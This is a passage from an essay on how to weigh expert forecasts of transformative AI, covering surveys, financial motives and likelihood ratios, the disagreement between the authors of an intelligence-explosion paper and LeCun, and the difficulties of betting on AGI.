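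Since 2021, organisations such as METR, Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute have begun to do some of this work full-time. They have produced much better data than Karnofsky had, but no consensus, and many of the people involved know each other and share assumptions. Although the question is now studied carefully, a skeptic can still object that these specialists have had little chance to learn from their mistakes, since the events they care about most haven't happened.

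Surveys are therefore good evidence of what researchers believe but much weaker evidence of what will happen. Grace says that the surveys refute the idea that nobody who works on AI is worried about it, and that policymakers have to rely on somebody's guesses in any case, but she doesn't consider the forecasts highly reliable. In an argument about the burden of proof, the surveys are mainly useful as evidence against a prior of around one in a million. If the chance of transformative AI this century were that small, it would be surprising for so many people who understand the technology to put it at around half.

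### Motive and testimony

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that much expert opinion on AI is closer to advertising. In *The AI Con*, they write that sellers use the term "AI" when they "will profit from getting others to believe that their technology is similar to humans". On this view, talk of approaching AGI is evidence of the companies' need for customers and investors, but it provides very little evidence about computers.

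In *"The AI Con" Con*, Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI can be well defined as a computer that performs cognitive tasks similar to those of humans, regardless of who profits from the term. His rule of thumb is that people who reject a theory because of its origin should probably be ignored.

His rule works for arguments that we can check. If a company publishes a proof, mathematicians can examine each step, and the company's share price doesn't affect whether the steps are valid. But speakers often make a confident statement without an argument, and then we have to judge it mostly by its source. Bentham's Bulldog himself considers the source when he says that people shouldn't brush aside the concerns of two winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. A financial interest is also a fact about the source, and it can weaken testimony just as credentials can strengthen it.

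The likelihood ratio measures how much a forecaster's interest in a claim weakens his statement as evidence. Suppose the head of a laboratory announces that AGI will arrive within three years. If it is that close, there is a 90% chance that he would say so. If it isn't, he might still say so 60% of the time, because the claim attracts money and staff. The ratio is 1.5, so his announcement still raises a 20% probability, but only to 27%. A well-informed academic with nothing to gain might say the same thing 60% of the time if it were true and 15% of the time if it were false. Her ratio is 4, which raises 20% to 50%.

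Some insiders have made statements that went against their own interests. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years working on model training there and at OpenAI. NDTV reports that he left before his equity in Anthropic vested. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports his warning that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of its race towards superintelligence. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." In his experience, executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in public.

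*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates that others in the industry then gave. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These are also forecasts of when AI capable of killing everyone will arrive, since it would have to be built first. Williams's figure therefore implies at least a 70% chance that such AI will arrive within three years under the same conditions, far more than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts seem to expect.

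Some warnings about AI may serve the interests of the companies that issue them. Most companies would lose customers by calling their product deadly, but an AI company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising its power, which some investors like. Rules that follow from such warnings may also burden smaller competitors more. Coxon's warning is harder to explain by self-interest because he gave up his job. His resignation is strong evidence that he was sincere but much weaker evidence that he was right, since the founders of AI sincerely but wrongly expected human-level machines within a generation.

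Skeptics have incentives too. Bender and Hanna have a book to sell, and a newsletter writer whose subscribers enjoy attacks on AI may lose some of them if he changes his mind. Academics who have spent their careers on rival methods stand to lose status and funding if large language models succeed. Skeptics can also build a good track record without knowing much about AI, since someone who predicts every January that AGI won't arrive that year will be right every year until it does. None of this refutes the skeptics' arguments, but it is a reason for readers to discount unsupported confidence on both sides.

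### When eminent researchers disagree

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) treats an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility and argues that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

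Their central calculation starts from full automation. Estimates from three areas of AI research suggest that each 1% increase in research effort would then improve the software enough to expand the automated workforce by 1.2% to 1.9%. Progress accelerates if that expansion is above 1%. If the figures stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the process, AI progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half.

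Chan and colleagues acknowledge possible obstacles to an explosion. The limited data available suggest that software alone couldn't cause one if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the size of AI systems, and nobody knows whether it does. They also say they lack direct evidence on how much slow processes, such as three-month training runs, would delay progress. They conclude that an explosion "could" happen and that governments should require companies to report how much of their research AI does.

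That conclusion needs much less evidence than a prediction would, and the evidence seems sufficient. Pachocki and Clark's involvement adds some weight because their employers would have to comply with the new rules. The number of signatures adds less than it appears to. If 22 people had each reached a conclusion independently, and each one's agreement had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio would be about 7,500. But if they all rely on the same few studies, the combined ratio might be little more than that of one careful reader. One of the 22 is Tom Davidson, so treating his signature and his reports as separate evidence would count his estimates of starting probabilities and explosive growth twice.

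LeCun disagrees with his fellow prizewinners. In September 2026, in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has as much experience of neural networks as almost anyone, but he also has a stake in the question because he founded a company to develop a different kind of AI. Like the more successful skeptics of the 1960s, he is criticising a method, so his view is a reason to expect delay unless his own approach or another works soon.

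The dispute depends on whether systems built on language models can learn to do research without people supplying the judgment. For a reader who can't assess the technical arguments, evidence on that question should count for more than the tally of prizes, two against one, or another famous name on either side.

### Bets

Asking people to bet is one way to find out how confident they are. Someone who says AGI by 2030 is certain but won't risk $100 on it at even odds seems to be exaggerating. A bet also requires the two sides to agree in advance on what would count as winning, which most public arguments about AI don't.

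It is difficult to agree on how to settle a bet about transformative AI. Jensen Huang says that AGI has arrived, and many researchers disagree, so a bet on "AGI" would probably end in a quarrel. The parties could choose something measurable instead, such as world economic growth above 30% in a single year. But the person who expected transformative AI would then lose if AI cured most diseases while the economy grew by 8%.

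Winning a bet on transformative AI may also be worth little, because nobody gets paid if AI kills everyone, and the winnings may hardly matter if it makes everyone rich. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2036, but expects a dollar to be worth only a tenth as much to her if it arrives. An even bet of $100 gives her a 60% chance of gaining the equivalent of $10 and a 40% chance of losing $100. On average she loses the equivalent of $34, so she should refuse the bet even though she thinks she would probably win. She would have to be about 91% sure of AGI before the bet became worthwhile. A skeptic doesn't have this problem, because he wins if AGI doesn't arrive and money keeps its value.

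One way to bet on the end of the world is for the skeptic to pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by the start of 2030. Caplan has to trust him to pay. The bet is also weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than it seems, because doubling the money in 13 years is equivalent to paying interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who saw no chance of the world ending might accept a loan on the same terms.

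Shorter-term bets on intermediate steps avoid most of these difficulties. Two people could bet on whether, by the end of 2028, a leading laboratory will report that AI completes week-long research tasks with almost no human intervention. An outside auditor could settle it, and the loser could pay while money still had its usual value. Someone who expects AI to automate research by 2028 has much less excuse for refusing this bet.
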